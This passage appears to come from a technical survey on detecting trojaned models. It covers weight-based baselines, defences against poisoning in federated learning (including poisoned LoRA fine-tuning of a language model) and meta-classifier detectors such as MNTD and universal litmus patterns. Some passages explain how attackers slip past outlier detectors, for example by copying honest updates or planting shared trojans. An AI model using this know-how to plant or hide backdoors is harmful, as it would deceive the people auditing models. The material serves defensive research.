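The auditor can get most of both benefits by fitting a separate mean for each task while estimating the noise from all tasks together. This means regressing the score on the task and using the residuals as the new scores. Suppose the suspect has only two same-task siblings, but the auditor also has three siblings from each of ten other tasks. The auditor estimates the mean for the suspect's task from the two siblings, and the noise around it from all the siblings. In the example, this catches 93% of the trojans, compared with 10% using the two siblings alone. The gain depends on run-to-run noise being about equal in every task, which an auditor with three siblings per task can check only roughly.

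Regression can fail when models fine-tuned for the same task share a trojan. If a share $p$ of the suspect's same-task siblings carry its trojan, the task mean rises by $p\delta$ and the suspect's lead over that mean falls to $(1-p)\delta$. With half the siblings trojaned, the signal in the example drops from 5 to 2.5, before counting the increase in estimated noise that the trojans cause. If everyone who fine-tuned for that task used the same poisoned dataset, the signal is zero. Regressing on numerical features of the recipe has a milder version of this risk. Poisoned examples make a dataset larger, so regressing on dataset size can remove part of the trojan's effect.

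Uploaders often don't say what a model is for, so the auditor has no task labels to regress on. The auditor can instead cluster the siblings by the similarity of their weight differences and score each model within its cluster. *GShield* (2025), a defence for models that many parties train jointly, groups updates by the angle between them and then fits a normal distribution to the behaviour it treats as benign. But a cluster may consist of uploads that share one trojan, and a clean model with a rare task ends up alone in its cluster, with nothing to compare it to.

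A third method works on the weight differences before any scoring. The auditor finds the directions along which ordinary fine-tunes move, puts them as unit-length, mutually perpendicular columns in a matrix $U$, and subtracts the suspect's movement along them:

$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v.$$

Suppose the subtraction removes the whole task effect and leaves the noise unchanged. A trojan at an angle $\theta$ to the removed directions keeps a share $\sin\theta$ of its length, so the signal in the example becomes $5\sin\theta$. At 30 degrees it is 2.5, still better than the pooled 1.6, but below about 18 degrees it is worse. The loss is greatest when the trojan's hidden behaviour resembles the model's ordinary task. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a clean twin on refusals, and it produced the same telltale words as the trojaned model, which suggests that such overlap happens.

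*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) separates LoRA adapters in a related way, decomposing a set of them into a structure that the benign ones share and a pattern specific to a contaminated one. It detects the contaminated adapter from contrasts between adapters. Its experiment uses Transformer models fine-tuned to copy sequences, a much narrower range of tasks than a public repository holds.

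### Federated learning and Krum

Researchers have studied this problem longest in federated learning, where many clients train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results. Client $i$'s update is $\theta_i - \theta_G$, its weights minus those of the shared model, so the clients' models in a round are siblings and their updates are weight differences. A malicious client can try to plant a trojan in the shared model through its update, and the server can see only the updates, not the training data.

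Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client that knows the other updates can move the average to any point it chooses. (In distributed computing, "Byzantine" participants are ones that may behave in any way.) Two malicious clients can also defeat a server that instead picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients send 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, and two malicious ones send 68 and 20. The mean of all seven is 20, and the mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks the malicious update of 20.

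Their rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server:

1. computes the squared distance between every pair of updates;
2. finds, for each update, its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours;
3. adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score;
4. applies the update with the lowest score.

In the example, $n-f-2$ is 3. Each update at 10 has neighbours at distances 0, 1 and 1, so it scores 2. The update at 20 scores 64 + 81 + 100 = 245 and the one at 68 scores 8,689, so Krum picks 10.

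*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) explains why the rule counts $n-f-2$ neighbours. An honest client has at least $n-f-1$ honest peers, so at least one is always left out, and it lies at least as far away as every neighbour that is counted. A malicious neighbour therefore adds no more to the client's score than that honest peer would.

Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, so it needs at least seven clients to tolerate two malicious ones. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with a small spread. With seven clients, two of them malicious, the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient (the direction in which the shared model should move) must be less than about 14% of the gradient's length.

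*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a version of Krum with one more neighbour, without assuming identical distributions. The squared distance between this version's choice and the honest mean is at most $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the variance of the honest updates. With $n=7$ clients, $f=2$ of them malicious, this factor is 10. The task effect in the earlier example multiplies the variance by ten, so it also makes the bound ten times as large.

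An auditor can treat a high Krum score as a sign of a trojan. This requires no labels or clean reference, but differences between clients that have nothing to do with a trojan also raise their scores.

### A floor under the error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that differences between clients' data can break such rules even without an attacker. If half the honest clients hold the value +1 and half hold −1, the right average is about 0, but Krum has to return +1 or −1. In an experiment, 20 honest clients learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When every client held the same mix of digits, Krum reached 98% accuracy. When the clients' data differed, Krum reached 90% and two rules based on medians fell to 80% and 83%, while plain averaging stayed at 99%.

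They then built an attack that relies only on this diversity. The malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, which over-represents that client's data. When five of the 25 clients were malicious and the clients' data differed, the model trained with Krum was 37% accurate, compared with 93% for averaging. No outlier test can detect the copies, because each is identical to an honest update.

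Their main theorem is that no rule can fully avoid the problem. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and ten send 10. The correct average is 1 if the ten are honest clients with unusual data, and 0 if they are malicious. The server receives the same numbers either way, so its answer must be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

More generally, let $a$ be the malicious share and $\zeta^2$ the variance between honest clients, which plays the part of $\tau^2$. When a share $a$ of clients differs from the rest as in this example, the unavoidable squared error in one of the two cases is at least

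$$\frac{a\,\zeta^2}{4(1-a)},$$

which for $a = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 9$ is the 0.25 just found. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a floor proportional to $a\zeta^2$ holds for every training algorithm, no matter how long it runs. The floor vanishes if there are no malicious clients or no differences between honest ones.

The theorem bounds the error of the shared model, not the error rate of a detector. But the same reasoning applies to screening, because a clean sibling with a different task can get the same score as a trojaned one.

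Federated learning can avoid the floor if the model has enough parameters to fit all the clients' data at once. The honest clients' disagreements then shrink as training goes on, and a malicious update stands out more. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training in this setting converges to the right answer if the disagreement is small enough relative to the malicious share. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that when honest disagreement grows with the size of the average gradient at a rate $B$, no algorithm can tolerate a malicious share of $1/(2+B^2)$ or more. That limit is a third for $B=1$ and a sixth for $B=2$, instead of the usual half. Finished fine-tunes with different purposes have no common end point, so their differences don't shrink like those of federated clients.

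One practical remedy, bucketing, averages random groups of $s$ updates before applying a rule such as Krum. This divides the variance between inputs by $s$ but can multiply the malicious share by $s$. With $s = 2$, Krum's accuracy in an experiment without attackers rose from 90% to 93%, and two median rules reached 96% and 97%. Bucketing suits a server because the server needs a good average, but an auditor judging one model gains little from blending it with others.

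### When unlike data raises false alarms

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) contains an early demonstration with image classifiers. The researchers divided photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the main dataset lacked, among one attacker and ten honest clients, and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven, but it takes only one update per round, so it rejects most clients' updates anyway. The result for Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, is more informative. It occasionally accepted an update trained on those photographs, but only when several honest clients who held them, the equivalent of same-task siblings, took part in the same round.

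Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, varied how unevenly the image categories were split among clients, using a parameter $\alpha$ for which smaller values mean more skew. They simulated 100 clients, ten of them taking part in each round, with one attacker that trained a fixed visual pattern into its model at the same learning rate as the honest clients. Each cell in the table below gives the share of malicious updates caught and the false-positive rate on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, for two outlier methods and for their own method, also called Coward.

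| Detector | Mild skew ($\alpha = 0.9$) | Medium skew ($\alpha = 0.6$) | Severe skew ($\alpha = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 98%, 22.4% | 96%, 22.7% | 2%, 33.1% |
| Flame (clusters updates by angle) | 97%, 22.6% | 95%, 22.8% | 5%, 32.8% |
| Coward | 98%, 2.9% | 100%, 4.3% | 98%, 8.6% |

The figures for Multi-Krum and Flame fit a rule that rejects three of the ten clients in every round. If the attacker is among the three, two of the nine honest clients are also rejected, which is 22%. If not, three of the nine are, which is 33%, so the extra false alarms are honest clients rejected in the attacker's place. Picking three clients at random would catch the attacker 30% of the time, and under severe skew both methods did much worse than that. Li and colleagues found the reason on another image set, where the attacker's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones and the detectors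 most often misjudged honest clients with large and variable updates. Detection fell less abruptly there, and Flame's rate was 99%, 69% and 62% as the skew grew.

In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on 20 clients, four of them malicious, with moderately skewed data ($\alpha = 0.5$). Flame caught nearly every attacker but rejected about 32% of the honest clients on all four image datasets. Snowball, another defence, rejected nearly 88% of them. Losing honest clients damaged the shared model, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy averaged 57% with Flame, against 70% with no defence.

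Flame's detection was perfect here but only 5% in the severe test by Li and colleagues. The skew was milder here, but the attackers also behaved differently. In Abacha and colleagues' experiments, the malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and the honest ones for two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to tell apart. In the score model, the two studies therefore differ in $\delta$ as well as $\tau$.

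Abacha and colleagues propose a defence that handles the task effect in two steps. It first picks the five layers in which the clients' updates differ most in direction, clusters the clients on those layers alone, and trusts the largest cluster. It then compares the rejected clients' updates with the average direction over many rounds, and readmits clients that it judges to be unusual but not malicious. The defence caught at least 98.8% of the attackers and kept false positives between 1.1% and 9.1%. The researchers chose the readmission threshold on one of the four datasets they report, so the results for that dataset may be slightly optimistic. The method also needs a majority of honest clients.

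In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), clients fine-tuned LoRA adapters for a language model with 8 billion parameters, and 30% of them trained on data that teaches harmful answers. On a pattern-matching test of safe behaviour, the shared model scored 91 with only honest clients and 52 with the malicious ones included. With each of seven established defences, among them Multi-Krum and Flame, it scored between 52 and 62. When the honest clients used a different collection of chat logs, most of the seven did slightly worse than no defence. With the original chat logs, a linear classifier trained beforehand on labelled honest and malicious updates brought the score back to between 84 and 92, depending on how it was applied.

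That result favours labelled examples over outlier tests, but it is not evidence about trojans, because the malicious clients had no trigger to hide. Their whole task was harmful answering, so the classifier was detecting the kind of difference between tasks that hides a trojan. Tao and colleagues report that the classifier became less reliable in later rounds as the shared model changed. They freeze its judgements after the early rounds or have each client train a separate adapter just for detection.

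A wider benchmark, *SoK* (2025), is consistent with these experiments. It found that every defence it tested against manipulated updates did better when clients' data were similar than when they differed, and that almost none was robust when they differed. FLTrust did best against such updates but, as Abacha and colleagues note, it needs clean reference data on the server. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, advises filtering clients more conservatively when their data differ and adding a trusted signal when they differ strongly.

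### Client updates and finished fine-tunes

The federated results apply only partly to screening, which is harder in some ways. Federated clients usually train for one task and differ in their data. Fine-tunes in a repository also differ in purpose, training recipe and adapter size, so $\tau$ is probably larger there. Some federated attackers also have to multiply their updates so that the trojan survives averaging with honest ones. This makes the updates easier to spot, but an uploader doesn't have to do it.

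A server also receives updates from the same clients over many rounds. Averaging a client's score over $R$ rounds cuts the run-to-run variance to $\sigma^2/R$ but doesn't change $\tau^2$, so in the example the pooled signal can rise only from 1.58 to 1.67. Comparing a client with its own earlier rounds works better because its task effect stays roughly the same and cancels. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a detector, FedMAST, that keeps such a history for every client and needs no trusted reference data. But this comparison can miss a client that has been malicious since its first round, and a finished fine-tune usually arrives as a single file with no history.

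The server can also intervene before training. In Coward, it plants a harmless trojan in the shared model before sending the model to clients. Honest training mostly preserves the planted trojan, while training in a second one tends to erase it, so the server flags clients whose models have lost it. Because each client's response to the planted trojan matters more than its distance from other clients, differences between clients' data harm detection much less. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use this method, because the trojan has to be planted in the base model before fine-tuning.

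Mistakes also have different consequences for the server and the auditor. A server that wrongly rejects a third of its honest clients still has a shared model, though a worse one, and can try again in the next round. An auditor with the same false-positive rate wrongly flags one in three clean models as trojaned.

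## Experiments that question the models: MNTD and universal litmus patterns

An auditor can also compare models by their behavior instead of their weights. Two detectors, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) and universal litmus patterns, run a model on a few specially made inputs and pass its outputs to a meta-classifier. To test them, their designers trained thousands of small networks, and every network in a given test did the same job. This sets the variance between tasks, $\tau^2$ in the previous section's score model, close to zero. The results show how well a trained detector separates clean models from trojaned ones under those conditions, but not how much worse it would do on siblings with different purposes.

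### Planting many kinds of trojan

Xu and colleagues designed MNTD for an auditor who can submit inputs to the suspect model and read the probability it assigns to each category, but who has neither its weights nor its training data. The auditor does need a small clean dataset for the same task. In the experiments, the attacker trained on half of the available training examples and the auditor had a separate 2%. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that was 30,000 images for the attacker and 1,200 for the auditor. The auditor therefore had 4% as much data as the attacker, not the 2% stated in the paper's summary.

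The auditor begins by training shadow models. The clean ones all learn from the small clean dataset and differ only in their random starting weights. The trojaned ones are harder to make, because the auditor doesn't know what the attacker planted. The solution in MNTD, which Xu and colleagues call jumbo learning, is to plant a wide assortment. For each trojaned shadow model, the auditor draws a trojan at random, applies it to a share $p$ of the training examples, and trains on the result. An example with input $x$ becomes

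$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t.$$

Here $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, $\alpha$ is its transparency, and $y_t$ is the label that the attacker wants. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. If a white trigger ($t = 1$) is placed over a dark pixel of brightness 0.2, then with $\alpha = 0$ the pixel becomes 1, so the trigger covers it completely. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is hard to notice. The formula can therefore describe both an opaque sticker and a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It also works for sound, where the mask selects a stretch of time.

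In the image experiments, about one in five shadow trojans covered the whole image, with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. The rest were squares 2 to 5 pixels wide at random positions. A quarter of these squares were opaque, and the others had a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. The pattern and the target label were random, and $p$ ranged from 5% to 50%.

For each task, the auditor trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models, plus 256 of each for validation. The shadow models performed poorly because they had so little training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the clean shadow models averaged 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models used as suspects.

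### Tuning the queries

The auditor then chooses $k$ inputs, the queries $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and runs every shadow model $f_i$ on all of them. Joining the outputs end to end gives a list of features for the model:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[f_i(x_1)\,\|\,f_i(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,f_i(x_k)\big].$$

For a task with $c$ categories, $k$ queries produce a list of $ck$ numbers. Xu and colleagues used ten queries, so a digit classifier, which may have millions of weights, is represented by 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turns these into a score.

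Random queries work to some extent, but a trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. So the auditor tunes the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters $\theta$ together:

$$\min_{X,\,\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\, b_i\big).$$

The label $b_i$ is 1 for a trojaned shadow model and 0 for a clean one, and $L$ measures the error of the prediction. The queries start as random noise. The meta-classifier's score is a differentiable function of the queries' pixels, so the auditor can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the error and adjust the pixels to reduce it. This requires the weights of the shadow models, which the auditor has. To screen a suspect, the auditor only submits the ten tuned queries, reads the outputs and runs the meta-classifier. Without tuning, the AUC fell by 30 percentage points in the worst case.

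Tuning the queries brings back some of the risk of overfitting, because ten queries of 28 by 28 pixels contain 7,840 adjustable values and there are only 4,096 labelled models. A good fit on the shadow models would therefore be weak evidence that the method works on other models. The results below are more trustworthy because they come from separate target models, trained on the attacker's data.

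Words are discrete, so an auditor testing a text model can't adjust them in small steps. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words, and fed those directly to the model. The auditor therefore needs access to the suspect model's first layer as well as its outputs.

Preparation took roughly 14 hours on one graphics card, with each shadow model taking about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier about two minutes. Screening a digit classifier then took 2.6 milliseconds.

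### How well MNTD did

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five tasks: recognising digits, classifying photographs, recognising ten spoken words, telling homes from businesses by their electricity use, and judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they trained 256 clean target models and 256 with each type of trojan.

Each cell in the table gives two AUCs. The first is for the meta-classifier described above, and the second is for a version that uses only clean shadow models.

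| Trojan | Digits | Photographs | Speech | Electricity | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch or inserted phrase | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.92, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.89, ≤0.50 |
| Faint overlay | 1.00, ≤0.50 | 0.95, 0.74 | 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 | – |
| All-to-all | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.70 | – | 1.00, 1.00 | – |
| Parameter attack | 1.00, ≤0.50 | 0.99, ≤0.50 | – | – | – |
| Latent attack | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.93, ≤0.50 | – | – | – |

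Jumbo learning averages 0.97 over the first two rows, which Xu and colleagues report as their main result. The shadow models in that test contained trojans similar to those in the targets. The researchers made sure that no shadow model reused a target's exact settings, but both sets of trojans included small squares and faint overlays drawn from overlapping ranges.

A screen with an AUC above 0.9 can still miss many trojans. If the scores of clean and trojaned models were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC of 0.92 for patches in photograph classifiers would mean catching a little over a third of the trojaned models at a 1% false-positive rate. The unrounded AUC of 0.998 for patches in digit classifiers would mean catching about 95%.

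The other three rows cover trojans that jumbo learning did not sample. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every category to the next one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4, instead of sending everything to one label. In a parameter attack, the attacker takes a finished network, computes a trigger tailored to it, and retrains it on inputs reconstructed from the network itself, without using the original training data. A latent attack hides the trojan in a base model, where it has no effect until someone fine-tunes the model for a particular task. Jumbo learning detected all three with an AUC of at least 0.93.

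MNTD also detected trojans with new trigger shapes. Xu and colleagues tried five, including an apple, a heart and a watermark, which changed far more pixels than the squares in the shadow models. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for digits and between 0.89 and 0.98 for photographs. With triggers made of several separate pieces, such as one pixel in each corner, the AUC was at least 0.93 on all five tasks.

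These generalisation tests are encouraging, but the researchers chose the unseen trojans themselves and could not cover everything an attacker might do. A randomised version of MNTD still averaged an AUC of about 0.9 against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

### Learning from clean models alone

The version of MNTD that uses only clean shadow models is the true outlier test, and it comes closest to comparing a suspect model with its clean siblings.

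The auditor trains the same kind of meta-classifier, but with a different objective:

$$\min_{X,\,\theta,\,\rho}\ \frac{1}{2}\,\ell_2(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\ \rho - \mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta)\big) - \rho.$$

A suspect that scores below the threshold $\rho$ counts as an outlier. The last term favors a high threshold, while the middle term adds a penalty for every clean model that scores below it. With $\rho = 1$, a clean model that scores 1.2 adds nothing to the sum and one that scores 0.9 adds 0.1. The weight of these penalties depends on $\nu$, and the term $\ell_2(\theta)$ keeps the meta-classifier's parameters small.

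This version had an AUC above 0.9 in five of the sixteen results in the table and was no better than chance in another five. It was nearly as good as jumbo learning for electricity meters, but useless for film reviews, faint overlays on digits and parameter attacks on either kind of image. Results varied widely with the type of trojan even within one task. The AUC was 0.99 for digit classifiers with a latent trojan and 0.50 or less for those with a parameter trojan.

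Xu and colleagues did not explain the failures, but their pictures of tuned queries suggest one reason. Queries from jumbo learning contain small local patterns much like triggers, while queries tuned only on clean models look more like ordinary digits. Nothing in the clean-only objective refers to trojans, so tuning favors inputs on which clean models agree, and a trojaned model is built to behave normally on normal inputs.

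Another possible reason is that the clean shadow models and the clean targets came from different populations. The targets had trained on 25 times as much data and were considerably more accurate. A conformal test would not be valid, because the shadow models and a clean target are not exchangeable. The AUC is less sensitive to this difference because it compares only clean and trojaned targets, but if the score partly depends on how much data a model trained on, that adds noise to both groups.

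A more recent benchmark suggests that ordinary variation between training runs is a further difficulty. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran several published detectors on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers. One of them, BARBIE, flags models whose scores fall outside boundaries set for benign ones. It caught 88% of the trojaned models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues think the main reason may be that their clean models were trained from scratch with different random seeds, which makes BARBIE's boundary less reliable. The wrongly flagged models did the same few tasks as the models used to set the boundaries, so differences in task did not cause these false alarms.

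### Universal litmus patterns

The other detector came out in the same year as MNTD and works in much the same way. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also tune a small set of inputs together with a classifier that reads the outputs. Given $N$ networks $f_n$ with labels $c_n$, they look for $M$ patterns $z_m$ and a classifier $h$ that solve

$$\min_{z,\,h}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(h(v_n),\, c_n\big) + \lambda\,\big(R(z_1)+\dots+R(z_M)\big).$$

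Here $v_n$ is a single list of network $f_n$'s logits for all $M$ patterns. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each category before turning them into probabilities. The regulariser $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. During training, Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random units in the networks so that the patterns would depend less on the details of any one network.

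They suggest this works because each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and a network that has learned to treat one of them as decisive will probably respond to the collage. They offer this as intuition and did not test it separately.

The experiments used 900 clean and 900 trojaned networks trained on digits, with ten trojaned networks for every pair of source and target categories. For photographs, they used 500 networks of each kind. For traffic signs, they used 1,000 of each kind in each of two architectures, one resembling VGG and the other ResNet. For Tiny-ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, they used 1,000 of each kind. The trojans were targeted, which here means that the trigger makes the network classify images from one chosen category as another. All the trojaned networks had an attack success rate above 90%.

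Each dataset had twenty small triggers, 7 pixels wide for Tiny-ImageNet and 5 for the others. The researchers put ten of them in the networks used to tune the patterns and the other ten in the test networks, so the detector was tested only on new triggers. For traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, they also used different pairs of source and target categories for tuning and testing.

To see whether tuning helped, they fed random images to the same networks and trained the same classifier on the outputs. The table compares the AUCs.

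| Task and network type | Five random images | One tuned pattern | Five tuned patterns | Ten tuned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (VGG-like) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (VGG-like) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs (VGG-like) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs (ResNet-like) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-like) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

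Random images are nearly enough to detect trojans in digit classifiers, where even one gave an AUC of 0.94. On every harder task they were close to useless, and five tuned patterns did far better. Success on digits alone is therefore weak evidence for any detector of this kind, and the same caution applies to MNTD's near-perfect digit scores.

Kolouri and colleagues do not report separate category pairs for the two tasks with a perfect score. On those tasks, a detector might do well partly by recognising that a network confuses, say, cats with ships, whatever the trigger. The lower scores on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet may reflect the stricter separation of category pairs as well as harder images.

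The patterns also detected weaker trojans. The main experiments used one poisoned image for every two clean ones. For digits, the researchers lowered this ratio in steps to one in a hundred, which should make the trojan subtler. Detection stayed above 95% with five tuned patterns but fell to almost 60% with five random images.

### Different data, architectures and triggers

Neither set of experiments used siblings like those in a model repository. Every image classifier in a given test had the same categories. The MNTD networks started from different random weights, and Kolouri and colleagues mention no pretrained base. MNTD has two partial exceptions. Its film-review classifiers all used the same fixed, pretrained word embeddings, and the models in its latent-attack test were fine-tuned before the detector was applied.

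These detectors do not need the models to share a base because they use outputs, and two networks' probabilities for "cat" can be compared directly, however different their weights. It is unclear whether a shared base would make detection from outputs easier, since in the TrojAI programme it helped methods that use weights but not those that search for triggers.

Models' outputs can be compared only if the models have the same categories. A digit classifier gives ten numbers per query and a traffic-sign classifier gives 43, and the numbers mean different things. The auditor therefore has to train a new population of shadow models for every task. For small networks, this took Xu and colleagues 14 hours. If each shadow model took an hour to train, 4,096 of them would take one machine 171 days.

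These experiments come closest to task diversity in a few tests where the shadow models differed from the suspects in some other way. Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on a different collection of handwritten digits, and the AUC for patch trojans fell only from 0.998 to 0.988. They then replaced the auditor's CIFAR-10 photographs with ten roughly matching categories from Tiny-ImageNet, using camels for horses and rockets for aeroplanes. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for faint overlays. So changing the photographs can lower the AUC even when the task is nominally the same, although the categories in this case did not match perfectly.

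Changing the architecture had a larger effect. For a task that separates dogs from cats, Xu and colleagues took six well-known network designs and tested MNTD on each after training it on the other five. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. They used only 32 clean and 32 trojaned shadow models per design, which probably lowered the scores. Each test also had only 16 clean and 16 trojaned targets, so an AUC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.08, and the differences between designs are within sampling error.

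Kolouri and colleagues also tested transfer between architectures, using traffic sign classifiers. They tuned litmus patterns on networks of one fixed design and applied them to networks with random depths and widths, 600 in the VGG style and 400 in the ResNet style. The patterns still worked within the same style but lost some sensitivity across styles, and the researchers recommend tuning on the architecture that the auditor intends to screen.

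Universal litmus patterns worked less well when the trigger changed size. Patterns tuned on networks with 7-pixel triggers detected 5-pixel triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and patterns tuned on 5-pixel triggers detected 7-pixel triggers with an AUC of 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns had scored 0.88 or 0.96 on traffic signs, depending on the architecture. MNTD handled much larger changes of shape, perhaps because its shadow models contained thousands of different triggers instead of ten. The tasks and networks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that it helps to include a wide variety of trojans in the training population.

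### How the two detectors fared later

Both detectors have since become baselines in papers on newer methods, where they mostly score poorly. Those scores should be discounted somewhat, because the people running the comparisons had an interest in the newer method and less reason to tune the older one. But the tests also include trojans and models that the original designers had not prepared for, which is what an auditor would face.

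In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) ran MNTD on the networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 contest. It did worse than their own method, which searches for a working trigger using only the model's outputs. Their method had a perfect AUC on every group of models in the contest except digit classifiers with patches, where its AUC was 0.9. They attribute MNTD's weakness to its shadow models, which did not resemble the models the organisers had attacked. For instance, some of the contest's patches were 10 by 10 pixels, while the squares MNTD samples are at most 5 by 5. But size alone can't explain the result, because MNTD did well on large unseen shapes in its own tests.

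Another objection to MNTD is that many auditors lack the resources it requires. A developer who has one finished model, a few clean examples and no way to train other models can't use a method that starts by training thousands of shadow models.

*TrojanDec* (2025), a paper on trojans in encoders, has the result closest to the case of a trojaned base model. An encoder is a network that turns images into lists of features, on which other people build classifiers. *TrojanDec* reports that the trojans in its encoders worked at least 99.98% of the time, yet MNTD's detection accuracy on them was between 50.5% and 55.7% for three downstream tasks, about as good as guessing. However, MNTD was designed to read a list of category probabilities, which an encoder doesn't produce, so this test was outside its intended setting.

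The most informative later test of universal litmus patterns involves semantic trojans, which are triggered by a whole kind of image instead of an added mark. For example, a trojaned classifier might label any picture of fruit a horse. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a consumer-protection authority that secretly orders a model from a training service and checks it for such a trojan. The authority chooses the data, architecture and training recipe, so it can train a matching pool of clean and trojaned models. The researchers tuned litmus patterns on 90 clean and 90 trojaned models and tested the patterns on 25 of each.

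The litmus patterns scored 0.28 on Youden's J, or 32 correct verdicts out of 50. Youden's J is the share of trojaned models caught minus the false-positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect screen scores 1. Random guessing would get at least 32 verdicts right about 3% of the time. Two detectors that look for triggers in the suspect model alone did no better than chance.

The paper adds, in fairness, that litmus patterns assume the training and test models have the same trigger. This overstates the limitation, since Kolouri and colleagues tested the patterns on new triggers. But all of their triggers were small patches, so they showed generalisation only to other small patches, and a category of fruit pictures is a very different kind of trigger.

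The researchers' own method scored 0.72. It uses the suspect to generate images meant to activate a category strongly while looking unlike that category's normal examples. It then compares the suspect's logits on these images with those of models in the pool.

Their method needed far fewer models than a meta-classifier. Using random pools of 28 models instead of all 180 lowered its average score only from 0.72 to 0.68. In a separate test with pools of 4 to 80 models, adding models brought no significant gain except when the pool was very small. MNTD also worked with fewer shadow models than its designers chose. It gave good results on digits and photographs with 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models, though adding more improved them further.

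A third comparison adds little detail but agrees with the others. *DeBUGCN* (2025) describes a detector that applies a graph network to a suspect model's weights. The detector beat litmus patterns and every other baseline on both datasets, with a peak accuracy of 99%.

The mystery-shopping researchers also describe a false alarm that better training data would not prevent. Their method flags a suspect whose outputs differ from the pool's, and a trojan is only one possible cause. A service that trains for fewer passes than it promised, or misreads its instructions, could be flagged too. They regard this as tolerable because the customer is getting a worse model than the one ordered. An auditor who downloads a stranger's fine-tune hasn't ordered a model and doesn't know how it was trained, so honest but unusual training would also count against the model.

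## The TrojAI competition populations

Researchers usually test their detectors on trojans they planted themselves. In TrojAI, one team built clean and trojaned models, and several other teams wrote detectors, which were scored on models those teams had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them. TrojAI scores show how well a detector works on new models from a familiar source. They are weaker evidence about trojans that someone else designs, because the organisers chose every trojan in the competition.

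### How a round worked

Each round covered one kind of model, such as image classifiers or malware detectors. The test team released a set of labelled models for training and kept a second set for scoring. In most rounds it also kept a third, the holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second. Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe the procedure in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. Each team submitted its detector and required software as a single file, and a server at NIST ran the detector on the withheld models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every twelve hours.

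The test team did not send out the unlabelled test models, although doing so would have been easier for everyone. Reese and colleagues wanted automatic tools, and people who had the models could have studied them by hand.

Each detector estimated the probability that a model carried a trojan. At first the main score was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer, averaged over the models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 if the detector answers 0.9, 6.9 if it answers 0.999, and infinite if it answers 1. Teams soon learned to clip their answers away from 0 and 1 to avoid the largest penalties, and the programme later switched to the AUC.

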